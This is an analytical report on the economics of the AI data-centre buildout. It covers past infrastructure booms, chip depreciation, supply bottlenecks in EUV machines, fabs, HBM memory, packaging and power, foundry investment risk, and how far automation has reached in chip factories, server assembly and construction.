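The US railway network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. Railway companies later abandoned about 63% of that peak mileage, but mostly decades after the boom, when cars and highways took their traffic. Wachter and Wachter argue from this history that a boom can lead to overbuilding and still bring a large, lasting gain in productivity. US output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, though railways were only one of the causes.

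The country gained from the new track, but Sequoia Capital notes that many investors lost money in the railway booms because it was hard to tell in advance which companies would succeed. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more fibre than customers needed at the time. The cables remained usable after the crash, and their owners could increase capacity by replacing the equipment at each end.

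Chips lose value faster than fibre or railway track because their replacements improve every year. If new chips provide 30% more computation per dollar each year, a dollar buys almost three times as much computation after four years. The owner of an old chip has to lower its price to match, even if the chip still works perfectly. The old chip also takes up power that a newer one could use to do more work. Customers can often move their computing to another data centre, whereas a railway may be the only line between two cities.

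A failed AI boom would probably leave less of lasting value per dollar spent than the railway or fibre booms did. The closest equivalent to the track and fibre would be the buildings, substations and grid connections, which make up about a third of the cost of a campus and which later owners could fill with new chips. The other two-thirds would be useful for only a few years, although cheap computing during those years would help companies that could not afford it before.

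### What happens to orders if expectations fall

*The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) lists several questions that were still open in July 2026, including whether customers would use the new capacity and whether lenders would keep absorbing the debt. Bad news on any of these could lower expectations before current revenue fell.

In *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) describes how investors' confidence in AI, or their loss of it, could be self-fulfilling. In his model, the economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. If investors expect a lot, the market values AI capital at more than it costs to build, so companies build more. As AI takes over work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Their saving eventually lowers interest rates, which justifies the high valuations. If investors lose confidence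 partway, valuations fall, companies stop building, and the capital wears out until the economy has only a little left.

Caballero presents this path as possible and does not claim that markets are following it. In his model, the conditions that would make the good outcome impossible include higher borrowing costs for AI companies and chips that become obsolete faster. Lenders raised the extra interest they charged hyperscalers in 2026, so one of these conditions has worsened.

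Companies would drop their uncommitted plans first. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote, US developers had about 36 gigawatts under construction and might add 200 gigawatts by 2032, so they could abandon most of the planned capacity before starting work on it.

Signed contracts are harder to get out of. The hyperscalers will owe most of the rent on their $1.09 trillion of future leases even if they no longer need the buildings. Anthropic's contracts with its main cloud suppliers bind it similarly. If a lab runs out of money, though, its cloud company and that company's lenders bear the loss.

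Suppliers are also at risk, because customers can delay orders or try to renegotiate them. A chip maker or builder may already have bought materials and hired staff for work that no longer has a buyer. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, adds that falling share prices would reduce household spending while suppliers of equipment and construction lost sales.

Most chips that are already running would stay on. Their owners have paid for them and would keep using them as long as the income covered electricity and other running costs, even if it fell far short of the $26.4 billion in the first example. If chip sales had stopped at the end of 2025 and every chip lasted exactly four years, the stock of AI compute would be only about 8% smaller after two years. It would be about a third smaller after three years, when the much larger purchases of 2024 would have worn out.

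New building could fall sharply even if AI succeeds. In Wachter and Wachter's mildest scenario, the first productivity boom is real but no other follows. Companies then need to spend only about $441 billion a year to replace worn-out equipment, 60% less than the estimate for 2027.

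## Why does more money not turn into more compute at once?

The factories that make AI chips, memory and chip-making machines are nearly full, and adding capacity can take years. Until the new capacity is ready, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices and larger supplier profits. Memory and advanced packaging were the tightest inputs in 2025, and the most advanced chip factories have since become a more serious limit.

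### How extra spending splits between price and quantity

Spending is price times quantity, so:

growth in quantity = growth in spending ÷ growth in price

If buyers spend 70% more on chips and prices rise 20%, they get 1.70 ÷ 1.20, or about 1.42, times as many chips. On a log scale, higher prices account for about a third of the growth in spending.

Improvements in chips can hide this effect. Suppose better chips would have let each dollar buy 1.5 times as much compute at steady prices. The higher spending would then have bought 2.55 times as much compute. With the 20% price increase, it buys about 2.1 times as much, so compute still grows quickly but buyers lose part of the gain.

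The split depends on how easily suppliers can produce more. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, which is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, then:

growth in quantity = (growth in spending)^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

The table applies this to a 70% rise in spending.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in price | Rise in quantity |
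|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 42% |
| 10 | 5% | 62% |

A factory running at full capacity has an elasticity close to zero over one month. Over three years, the elasticity could be 2 or more, because the owner has time to build and equip another factory.

Memory is the clearest current example. Tight supply has raised the prices of HBM and ordinary computer memory, according to a summary of ASML's July 2026 results call in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Samsung, one of the three HBM makers, forecast third-quarter operating profit over 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

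Samsung's profit can rise 780% without a similar rise in memory prices. If a product costs $80 to make and sells for $100, the maker earns $20. If the price doubles and the cost stays the same, the maker earns $120, six times as much. Samsung also sells many other things, so its profit is only a rough sign of how memory prices changed.

Epoch AI estimates that HBM makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, so a 30% rise in HBM prices would raise that cost by about 19%.

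Suppliers' profit margins have also risen. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 62.3% in the fourth, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it was 66.4%. If production costs per wafer had not changed, prices would have had to rise by about 20% over the year to produce that increase. But TSMC attributes much of the improvement to lower costs and fuller factories, so its prices probably rose by less.

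ASML's gross margin rose from 51.6% to 57.5% over the same year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Strong sales of upgrades for older machines helped. ASML has also agreed new prices with its main customers, but these won't affect its results until 2027, or fully until 2028.

### Five physical limits

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so the scarcest of them limits how many chips can be finished. If there were enough processors for 60% more chips, enough packaging for 40% more and enough memory for 20% more, chip designers could make only 20% more chips, however much they spent. Most of the extra money would go to the memory makers, because the other parts are useless without memory.

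| Limit | Recent capacity | AI's share | Expansion plans | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | about 65 new machines in 2026 | unclear | about 85 in 2027, possibly 110 in 2028 | many new orders are for 2028 |
| Leading-edge fabs | about 360,000 wafers a month in late 2025 | 11–12% in 2025 | several new fabs in 2027 and 2028 | 5–7 years for a new process, less for another fab using an existing one |
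| HBM | $11.2 billion of sales in the last quarter of 2025 | over 90% in 2025 | memory makers are buying far more tools | shortage likely through 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 80–90% in 2025 | 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026 | capacity grew almost fivefold in two years |
| Power | about 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026 | small share of all electricity | about 100 GW of gas turbines over five years | about 2 years for a large data centre, over 5 to connect a large power source |

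### EUV machines and leading-edge fabs

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 that year, planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. By October it no longer expected those increases to meet demand. Nearly all of the expanded EUV capacity through 2027 already has buyers, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*.

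Even TSMC, ASML's largest customer, may not get enough machines in 2027. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 machines ASML makes that year but needs about 45 (quoted in Lapedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*).

EUV machines are expensive, but they cost little compared with the spending that depends on them. ASML sold 17 in the third quarter for $4.59 billion, or about $270 million each. At that price, 65 machines cost $17.6 billion, a little over 2% of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex. Doubling the price would add little to the cost of compute, but losing the machines would stop chip production. Akimitsu makes the same argument about early steps in the supply chain generally.

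Chipmakers can also increase the output of each machine. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. Upgrading machines already in fabs can add capacity faster than constructing a new building.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates fab capacity from TSMC's revenue. It divides the revenue from two generations of chip technology, called 3-nanometre (3 nm) and 5 nm, by typical wafer prices of about $20,000 and $17,500, then adds roughly a tenth for other manufacturers. This gives 1.09 million wafers in the last quarter of 2025, 30% more than a year earlier. Because the prices are fixed, a price increase would show up as extra wafers. Epoch AI's 3 nm figures for TSMC in 2025 are 4–13% above those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

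TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on capex in 2026, with 70–80% going to advanced processes, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, instead of the usual four or five, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Analysts on average expect capex of about $75 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion.

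But more money can bring fab opening dates forward only a little. In April 2026, TSMC expected its second Arizona fab to be ready in the second half of 2027, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. By October, after TSMC had raised its budget, the expected date was the third quarter of 2027, which NOWnews describes as slightly ahead of plan. TSMC expects volume production to start at a new 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and at a fab in Japan in 2028. It also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

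TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach high output. Adding a fab for an existing process is much faster. In October, for example, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan that it expects to start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. It can also convert 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production, which adds capacity for newer chips but reduces it for older ones.

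Spending a capex budget also takes time, so a larger budget does not add capacity at once. TSMC's capex was $13.84 billion in the third quarter and $40.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach the bottom of its full-year capex range, TSMC would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third, though large payments may fall late in the year.

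### Memory and packaging

The three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold about $35 billion of it in 2025, up from $18 billion in 2024. By May 2026, they had effectively sold their entire supply and the shortage looked likely to last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Some large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV lithography machines to equip them.

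The dollar figures combine growth in quantity with increases in price. Part of the extra spending bought more memory, because newer chips use much more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200.

Memory makers are responding to the shortage by buying more equipment, and ASML expects its sales of memory-related equipment to rise by about 75% in 2026. But the machines need finished factory space and time to reach full output, which is partly why the shortage may not end before 2028.

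Packaging has grown faster. TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS, places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The range expected for the end of 2026 implies growth of roughly 40% that year, about half the 2025 rate.

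Adding packaging capacity is also cheaper than adding leading-edge fabs. TSMC set aside 10–20% of its 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Even so, Wei said in October that large yearly expansions could not fully meet demand. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company would work to provide enough CoWoS capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

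### Power and grid connections

AI uses a small share of the world's electricity, but a data centre needs hundreds of megawatts in one place. Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Romeo Dean estimate in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that building a data centre of a gigawatt or more takes about two years. Connecting a large new source of electricity to the US grid takes more than five years. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines.

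The three largest turbine makers expected to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines over five years, for $100 billion. Data centres have to compete with utilities for these turbines. Patel and Dean argue that AI companies could afford to pay double, because power generation makes up only about 7% of the cost of a data centre. Doubling the price would bring in an extra $100 billion, equal to 20 years of the turbine makers' combined capital spending, which could pay for a very large expansion.

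More flexible data centres could also make better use of existing power lines. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. That is more than twice the capacity of all AI data centres at the start of 2026. This spare grid capacity is spread across the country, so it suits many medium-sized sites better than one very large site.

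Wafer supply may be a tighter limit than power. In January 2026, TSMC's managers said that the company's wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI and that large cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Particular sites could still face long delays, and builders there also have to find enough electricians and other skilled workers.

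### Why AI's share of each input matters

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. It adds the chips each company sold to those still in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, then uses each chip's size and design to work out the wafers, packaging and memory required. Because manufacturers use these inputs weeks or months before the chips are sold, Epoch AI compares the amounts required with supply from that earlier period.

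World supply on this basis was 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers, about 600,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the shares are slightly different, at about 11% for advanced processors and, after TSMC's expansion, 80–85% for packaging. The estimates leave out Google's and Amazon's inventories, so they probably understate those companies' use a little. Errors of this size would still leave a large gap between processors and the other two inputs.

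When AI uses a small share of an input, its makers can get more by outbidding other customers:

largest possible increase without new capacity = 1 ÷ AI's current share

AI chips use 12% of advanced wafers, so they could in principle get 8.3 times as many if phones, PCs and everything else got none. But they already use 90% of packaging and HBM, so taking the rest would give them only 1.1 times as much. Almost all further growth in packaging and HBM for AI chips therefore has to come from new capacity.

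The 12% figure understates how tight supply now is, because Nvidia's newest chips are moving to 3 nm, and 3 nm wafers made up only about 41% of all advanced wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If the four designers had needed the same number of wafers that quarter but all at 3 nm, they would have used about 27% of the 3 nm supply. They could then have increased their use to at most 3.7 times that amount, and phone makers would pay heavily to keep some of that supply.

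The 90% figure probably overstates the constraint on HBM supply. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, and its makers also produce ordinary DRAM for phones and computers. They can move some of that production to HBM, although this takes time and raises the price of other memory. Wei has said that higher component prices are hurting sales of consumer products, so AI buyers may already be pricing out some other customers.

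### Why a foundry may build less than its customers want

Foundries, the companies that make chips for others, invest far less than chip designers earn, according to Patel and Dean. Nvidia was on course to earn about $100 billion in 2025, enough to cover all of the foundry TSMC's capital spending for the previous three years. Patel and Dean estimate that Nvidia used about 20% of TSMC's capacity. Its share of the $150 billion TSMC had spent on capital over five years was therefore $30 billion, or $6 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Nvidia's revenue from this capacity was about $200 billion.

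They call the difference a "fab capex overhang", meaning that AI companies could afford far more factory capacity than anyone has built. The $6 billion leaves out many costs, including memory, TSMC's staff and materials, and Nvidia's own research. Adding them would shrink the difference, but probably not enough to undermine the argument. Foundries are now responding by spending more. TSMC's budget for 2026 alone is about 40% of what it spent in those five years.

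TSMC also has the money to build more. In the second quarter of 2026, its operations brought in NT$783 billion (about $25 billion), and it spent 63% of that on capex. It held another $110 billion in cash and securities. But if it built more and the orders stopped, it would bear most of the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra fab costs a foundry $20 billion. If AI demand lasts, the fab's future profits are worth $35 billion today, so the foundry gains $15 billion. If demand collapses, those profits are worth $5 billion, so it loses $15 billion. The foundry should build only if it thinks demand has at least a 50% chance of lasting.

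A chip designer might earn $100 billion from the additional chips the same fab would make. It would then want the fab built even if demand had only a 14% chance of lasting and it had to bear the $15 billion loss itself. If the chance is between about 13% and 50%, the fab is worth the risk for the chip designer but not for the foundry.

A large foundry also has to consider how making more chips affects their price. If 10% more output lowers the price of all its wafers by 5%, its revenue rises by only 4.5%. But a long shortage encourages customers to help its rivals, such as Samsung, Intel or Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is planning in Texas. With so many fabs under construction, TSMC looks more worried about a fall in demand than interested in keeping chips scarce.

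TSMC checks demand in unusual detail before it builds. It plans capacity with its customers and its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies. It has also sent staff to the United States to inspect data centres and their power supply, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). The inspections reassured TSMC, and Wei promised to expand at full speed, but the company remained cautious about 2027 because of weak consumer demand. It has also kept some freedom to slow down. Wei told an analyst that the schedule for TSMC's $265 billion investment in Arizona would depend on the market.

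Turbine makers have even more reason for caution. They expanded heavily in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to soar. It didn't, and the overcapacity nearly bankrupted some of them. Their factories need decades of orders to pay off, while an AI company may be planning only three years ahead.

Prepayments can move this risk to the customer. Suppose the designer in the example pays $10 billion in advance for wafers and loses that money if it cancels. The foundry's possible loss falls from $15 billion to $5 billion, so it needs only a 25% chance that demand will last. The reported offers to finance SK Hynix's expansion would work similarly.

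Long contracts with minimum payments have the same effect if the customer can still pay after demand collapses. A promise from a profitable hyperscaler is therefore worth much more to a supplier than the same promise from a lab that depends on investors. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says chipmakers are building faster because their customers have signed more long-term commitments.

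Neither arrangement makes a fab quicker to build. If capacity is already full, a prepayment may only move one customer ahead of another, and the total supply of chips stays the same until the new capacity opens.

### How much compute could the world's EUV machines make?

Europe 2031, a scenario about AI and Europe's place in it, estimates an upper limit on AI compute from the number of EUV machines. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, it assumes about 700 machines by 2031. In theory, they could produce chips for 780–870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half their capacity went to AI, the total would be 390–430 gigawatts, which is above the scenario's forecast of about 370 gigawatts in 2031.

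A total of 700 machines by the end of 2031 looks low. ASML plans to make 260 machines from 2026 to 2028. If it then made 110 a year, it would have added 590 by the end of 2031, so a total of 700 would mean that chipmakers had only 110 at the end of 2025. That is two and a half years of shipments at the 2025 rate of 44 a year, and ASML had been selling the machines for much longer, so the true number was almost certainly higher. However, machines that arrive in 2030 or 2031 can make few chips before the period ends.

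Assuming that AI uses half of all EUV capacity, averaged over the whole period, is bold. The four largest designers used only about an eighth of advanced processor wafers in 2025. Memory production also uses EUV, which raises AI's share, but phones and computers need memory too. If AI's share starts well below half, it has to rise well above half later to reach that average.

| AI's average share of EUV capacity | AI compute the machines could make, 2026–2031 |
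|---|---|
| 30% | 234–261 GW |
| 40% | 312–348 GW |
| 50% | 390–435 GW |
| 60% | 468–522 GW |

The comparison with 370 gigawatts also mixes the total stock of chips with new production. About 30 gigawatts already existed at the start of 2026, so the EUV machines have to add about 340 gigawatts, plus enough to replace chips that retire. AI would need 39–44% of EUV capacity if no chips retire, and 43–48% if all the chips from before 2026 retire by 2031. It would need more if some chips made in 2026 and 2027 also retire.

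Faster machines would raise the limit. ASML has demonstrated a more powerful light source that should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, 43% more than the current model, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). However, most machines in use then will be older models. If the estimate assumes today's speed and the average machine becomes 13% faster, AI compute could reach the forecast level with 35–39% of capacity, not counting the capacity needed to replace old chips.

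Newer processes could cancel that gain if they need more EUV exposures per wafer. A 25% increase would more than offset machines that are 13% faster. Memory and packaging could also hold production below the EUV limit, as Europe 2031 acknowledges. The calculation therefore makes 1,000 gigawatts by 2031 look very unlikely, but it does not show whether 300 or 500 gigawatts is closer to what the industry could build.

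## How much of the work in the supply chain is automated today?

Machines carry the wafers and schedule the tools in leading chip factories, but people still repair those tools, assemble most AI servers and wire new data centres. Labour makes up less than 2% of the cost of processing a wafer, so automating more of a chip factory would save little in wages. Avoiding delays could be a much larger benefit, because a shortage of engineers or electricians can hold up a project worth billions of dollars.

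### Chip factories and their tools

Fabs automated transport early because wafers became too heavy to carry by hand in large numbers. When the industry moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers in the early 2000s, each wafer's area grew 2.25-fold. Overhead hoists and standard carriers then became normal in the new fabs, according to ManufacturingTomorrow. A hoist runs along a ceiling rail, picks up a sealed box of wafers and lowers it onto the next tool. SEMES, a South Korean hoist maker, had shipped 10,000 of them by 2024, according to Digital Today.

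Software decides where each box of wafers goes next. TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that it uses AI to schedule its tools and machine learning to look for defects and signs of equipment failure. It also uses virtual metrology, which generally means predicting a wafer's measurements from sensor readings so that fewer wafers have to be physically measured. TSMC is also extending automated transport in advanced packaging, where it says four kinds of carrier can share one rail. In describing these systems, TSMC does not say how much any of them raised output or reduced labour.

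TSMC gives few figures on automation, but its *An Innovation Pioneer* says that machines for packing and unpacking wafers remove 13 million manual tasks a year. If each task took one minute, that would be about 217,000 hours, or the work of only about 110 full-time employees. TSMC began developing the system in 2015 and had installed it in most of its Taiwanese fabs by January 2022.

TSMC's workforce has kept growing despite the automation. The figures below come from the 2024 annual report of TSMC, with growth calculated from them.

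| Job | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 7,861 | 8,737 | 11% |
| Professionals | 36,807 | 40,477 | 10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 9,235 | 10,207 | 11% |
| Technicians | 22,575 | 24,404 | 8% |
| Total | 76,478 | 83,825 | 10% |

Much of the remaining work is keeping the tools running. Software may detect that a part is wearing out, which makes the repair easier to plan, but somebody still has to open the tool, replace the part and check that the next wafers come out correctly. TSMC is also introducing robots, and wearable devices that connect remote teams, mainly to make its employees more productive.

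People also assemble the lithography machines. ASML planned to make 65 EUV machines in 2026, so a robot built for a step that occurs once per machine would be used little more than once a week, and ASML would struggle to recover the robot's cost. ASML also ships each machine in parts, which engineers reassemble in the customer's fab.

Computers already do most of the calculation needed to design masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. Light blurs very fine patterns, so software calculates a distorted pattern that will print correctly. Faster processors and AI can shorten the wait for a new chip's masks, but they replace few workers and don't increase wafer output at a fab already running at full capacity.

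TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) estimates wafer costs by modelling individual tools and process steps. It puts labour below 2% of the total and equipment well above two-thirds. Labour costs roughly three times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, yet TechInsights finds that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona. If labour were 20% of the cost, tripling its price would have raised the total by 40%.

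TSMC's company-wide wage bill is larger, at about 10% of revenue. Pay and benefits average about $136,000 for more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*, or about $12 billion in total. Revenue in 2025 was NT$3,809 billion (about $120 billion), according to insideHPC's *TSMC Reports December 2025 YoY Revenue Up 20.4%* (2026). The wage bill includes about $6.5 billion in bonuses and profit-sharing, according to t.media, and it also covers researchers and managers, so the 2% figure is the better guide to what a more automated factory floor could save.

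### Server assembly

Server plants are much less automated. Instrumental, which sells inspection software to manufacturers, says AI server assembly is largely manual, with more than 30 trays in a rack and hundreds of connectors to join. In Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, Jensen Huang says a rack of GB300s, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, has 1.5 million parts, weighs two tons and costs $4 million.

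Industrial robots typically repeat one task and need extensive engineering before they can do another (The Indian Express, *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*). Such robots suit a product that stays the same for years, but Nvidia changes its servers often. Human labour is often still better for manufacturers that need flexibility, according to Fortune (2025). The start-up Skild AI is trying to make robots more flexible with a single AI model that can control many kinds of them. In March 2026 it announced that its software would run robots on the Houston lines of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that builds many of Nvidia's servers.

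In October 2026 Nvidia and Foxconn published unusually detailed results for robots doing two difficult steps on the test trays that Nvidia uses to check GB300 systems before shipping them. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that the robots correctly fitted the busbar, a metal bar that carries power, more than 95% of the time. This took 160 seconds, and the targets were 99.5% and 124 seconds. The robots plugged in cables with 90–95% success at 40 seconds each, or 160 seconds for the four cables in a tray, compared with a target of 72 seconds for all four.

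Small error rates add up over several steps. If the 90–95% success rate applies to each cable and errors are independent, a robot would fit the busbar and all four cables correctly in only 62–77% of trays. A worker would have to find and fix the rest. Nvidia says the technology is not ready for mass use, partly because the robot arms do not yet coordinate well.

In Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026), the companies claim that robots improved the success rates of these steps. But the published results include no success rate for workers, so they do not show that robots make fewer mistakes than people. According to UDN's *輝達分享與鴻海最新自動化成果 機器人組裝GB300成功率突破95%*, the overall speed standard is that robots take no more than twice as long as a skilled worker.

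UDN also reports that a Foxconn subsidiary built racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, on a "100% automated" line. Vera Rubin may be easier for robots to assemble, or "100% automated" may describe only some of the steps. Without a count of the workers on the line, the claim is weak evidence that people no longer do this job.

Foxconn's humanoid robots do even less of the work so far. Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025) reported a plan to use them in Houston, with a target of early 2026. At GTC 2026, an Nvidia conference, a Foxconn engineer said the company would start with "fewer than 10" in mid-April (Tuddenham and Sahota, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*, 2026). In a demonstration, the wheeled robots moved parts and fastened screws. The engineer had no timeline for harder tasks. By the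 end of October, Foxconn had deployed more than 10 at its Texas sites (Reuters, *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble*, 2026).

Laboratory results are more impressive but easy to misread. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes AI coding agents that wrote and improved the programs controlling robot arms. The arms learned to fit graphics cards and cut cable ties, with a 99% success rate when they had up to eight attempts at each subtask. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded 44% of the time would reach the same rate. These robots learned from each failure, so the comparison is not exact, but a factory needs the first attempt to work. The speed of programming may matter more than the success rate. Eight agents working together solved a task in about two hours, which could make robots practical for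 products that change every year.

### Construction and electrical work

People still do most of the work of building fabs and data centres. Robots mark out floor plans or drill ceilings on some sites, but electricians have to pull cables through crowded spaces, connect them and test the result, in layouts that differ from site to site. Builders can move part of this work into factories, where it is more repetitive and easier to automate, by ordering power and cooling equipment in finished modules. People still have to connect the modules on site.

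Inexperienced workers can make a fab much more expensive to build, even though labour is a tiny part of what it later costs to run. TechInsights' rule of thumb is that the first fab at a new site with a new, unskilled workforce costs about 150% of the normal amount. That would add about $10 billion to a fab that would normally cost $20 billion. Machines that did the hardest work reliably could avoid some of this extra cost, a saving that a calculation based only on wages would leave out.

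### What companies say AI has achieved

Companies report large gains from AI in their factories, but every figure in this table comes from a company that uses or sells the systems. EconoTimes' *Foxconn Reports 2.48x Faster Training on DGX SuperPOD With DGX GB200 Systems* (2026) reports the Foxconn figure, and Nvidia (2026) reports the Wistron figures.

| Use of AI | Claimed effect | Source of the claim |
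|---|---|---|
| Production scheduling at Foxconn | 25% less scheduling labour | Foxconn |
| Defect detection at Wistron's server plant in Texas | 5–20% better | Nvidia |
| Digital model of the Wistron plant | simulation 15,000 times faster | Nvidia |
| Inspection during final assembly of Nvidia systems | up to 14 days saved | Instrumental |

We can infer little about output from most of these numbers. A digital model lets engineers test a factory layout before they build it, and running the model 15,000 times faster would cut a one-day simulation to about six seconds. But if engineers needed only a few simulations, a year-long construction project would finish only a few days sooner. Foxconn's schedulers are probably a small part of its workforce, so saving a quarter of their time would barely change the cost of a server.

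Nvidia's 20% improvement in defect detection is hard to interpret without knowing what share of defects inspectors found before. If they already found 90%, a 20% increase would mean finding 108%, so either they found a smaller share or Nvidia is measuring something else. Digital Today reports that companies with smart monitoring scrapped 22% fewer wafers. If a fab previously scrapped 5% of its wafers, that reduction would raise the number of good wafers by a little over 1%.

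TechInsights' estimate is independent of TSMC, but it measures labour's share of cost, not the effect of AI. A convincing test of AI's effect would compare the good units and working hours on similar production lines with and without AI.

### The cost-share bound

The share of labour in a product's cost limits how much money automation can save on wages:

largest saving = labour's share of cost × fraction of labour automated

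compute per dollar afterwards = compute per dollar before ÷ (1 − saving)

If labour is 10% of the total cost and machines take over half of that labour at no cost, the total cost falls by 5%. A fixed budget then buys 1 ÷ 0.95 times as much, or about 5.3% more. The actual gain would be smaller because machines cost money.

| Labour's share of cost | Extra compute if half is automated | Extra compute if all is automated |
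|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 11% |
| 30% | 18% | 43% |

Compute buyers gain only if suppliers pass the savings on, which they have little reason to do while chips are scarce.

The bound also depends on whose labour it includes. TechInsights' 2% leaves out the wages that toolmakers and their suppliers pay, which are part of the price of the equipment. Suppose, to illustrate, that those wages make up 30% of the equipment's price and equipment makes up two-thirds of a wafer's cost. Labour's total share would then be about 22%, and automating all of it at no cost would let the same budget buy about 28% more wafers, compared with about 2% more from automating only the fab's own labour.

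### When time matters more than wages

The cost-share bound can badly understate the value of automation when skilled workers are scarce. Suppose that electricians account for $1 billion of the $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Robots that did half their work at no cost would save $500 million, or 1% of the total. If the robots also let the site open six months earlier, the owner would collect about $6.5 billion in additional early rent, at the $13 billion a year that a gigawatt cost OpenAI in 2025. If the chips were already on site, much of that rent would otherwise be lost permanently, because chips lose value even when unused.

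A shorter lead time can also increase the amount of compute in use. If sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year but every project opened three months earlier, the compute starting work in any given month would be about 26% higher (2.5 to the power of 0.25). If every rack gained Instrumental's 14 days, the increase would be about 3.6%. That is more than the extra compute a budget would buy if machines did all of a fab's wafer processing labour for free. These increases happen only once, and growth then continues at its previous rate.

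TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, worries that there will not be enough engineers and technicians, partly because of Taiwan's low birth rate, according to Focus Taiwan. The consultancy McKinsey projects a shortfall of more than 200,000 engineers in Asia-Pacific by 2030, t.media reports, and TSMC has already sent thousands of employees to Arizona.

If software saved TSMC's roughly 41,000 professionals 5% of their time, it would free the equivalent of about 2,000 people. Their pay comes to about $280 million a year, only 0.2% of TSMC's revenue. But TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs, and 2,000 experienced people could help get them running sooner.

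Saving time helps only if it shortens the slowest step. A data centre that electricians finish three months early will still stand empty if its chips or its grid connection arrive on the original date. The calculation for the whole industry therefore holds only if chip production speeds up as well.

### How many robots could companies make?

Automating much more of the physical work would take robots that can handle varied tasks, and factories would first have to make them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated current robot production and fitted growth trends to data from 2022 to 2025.

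| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
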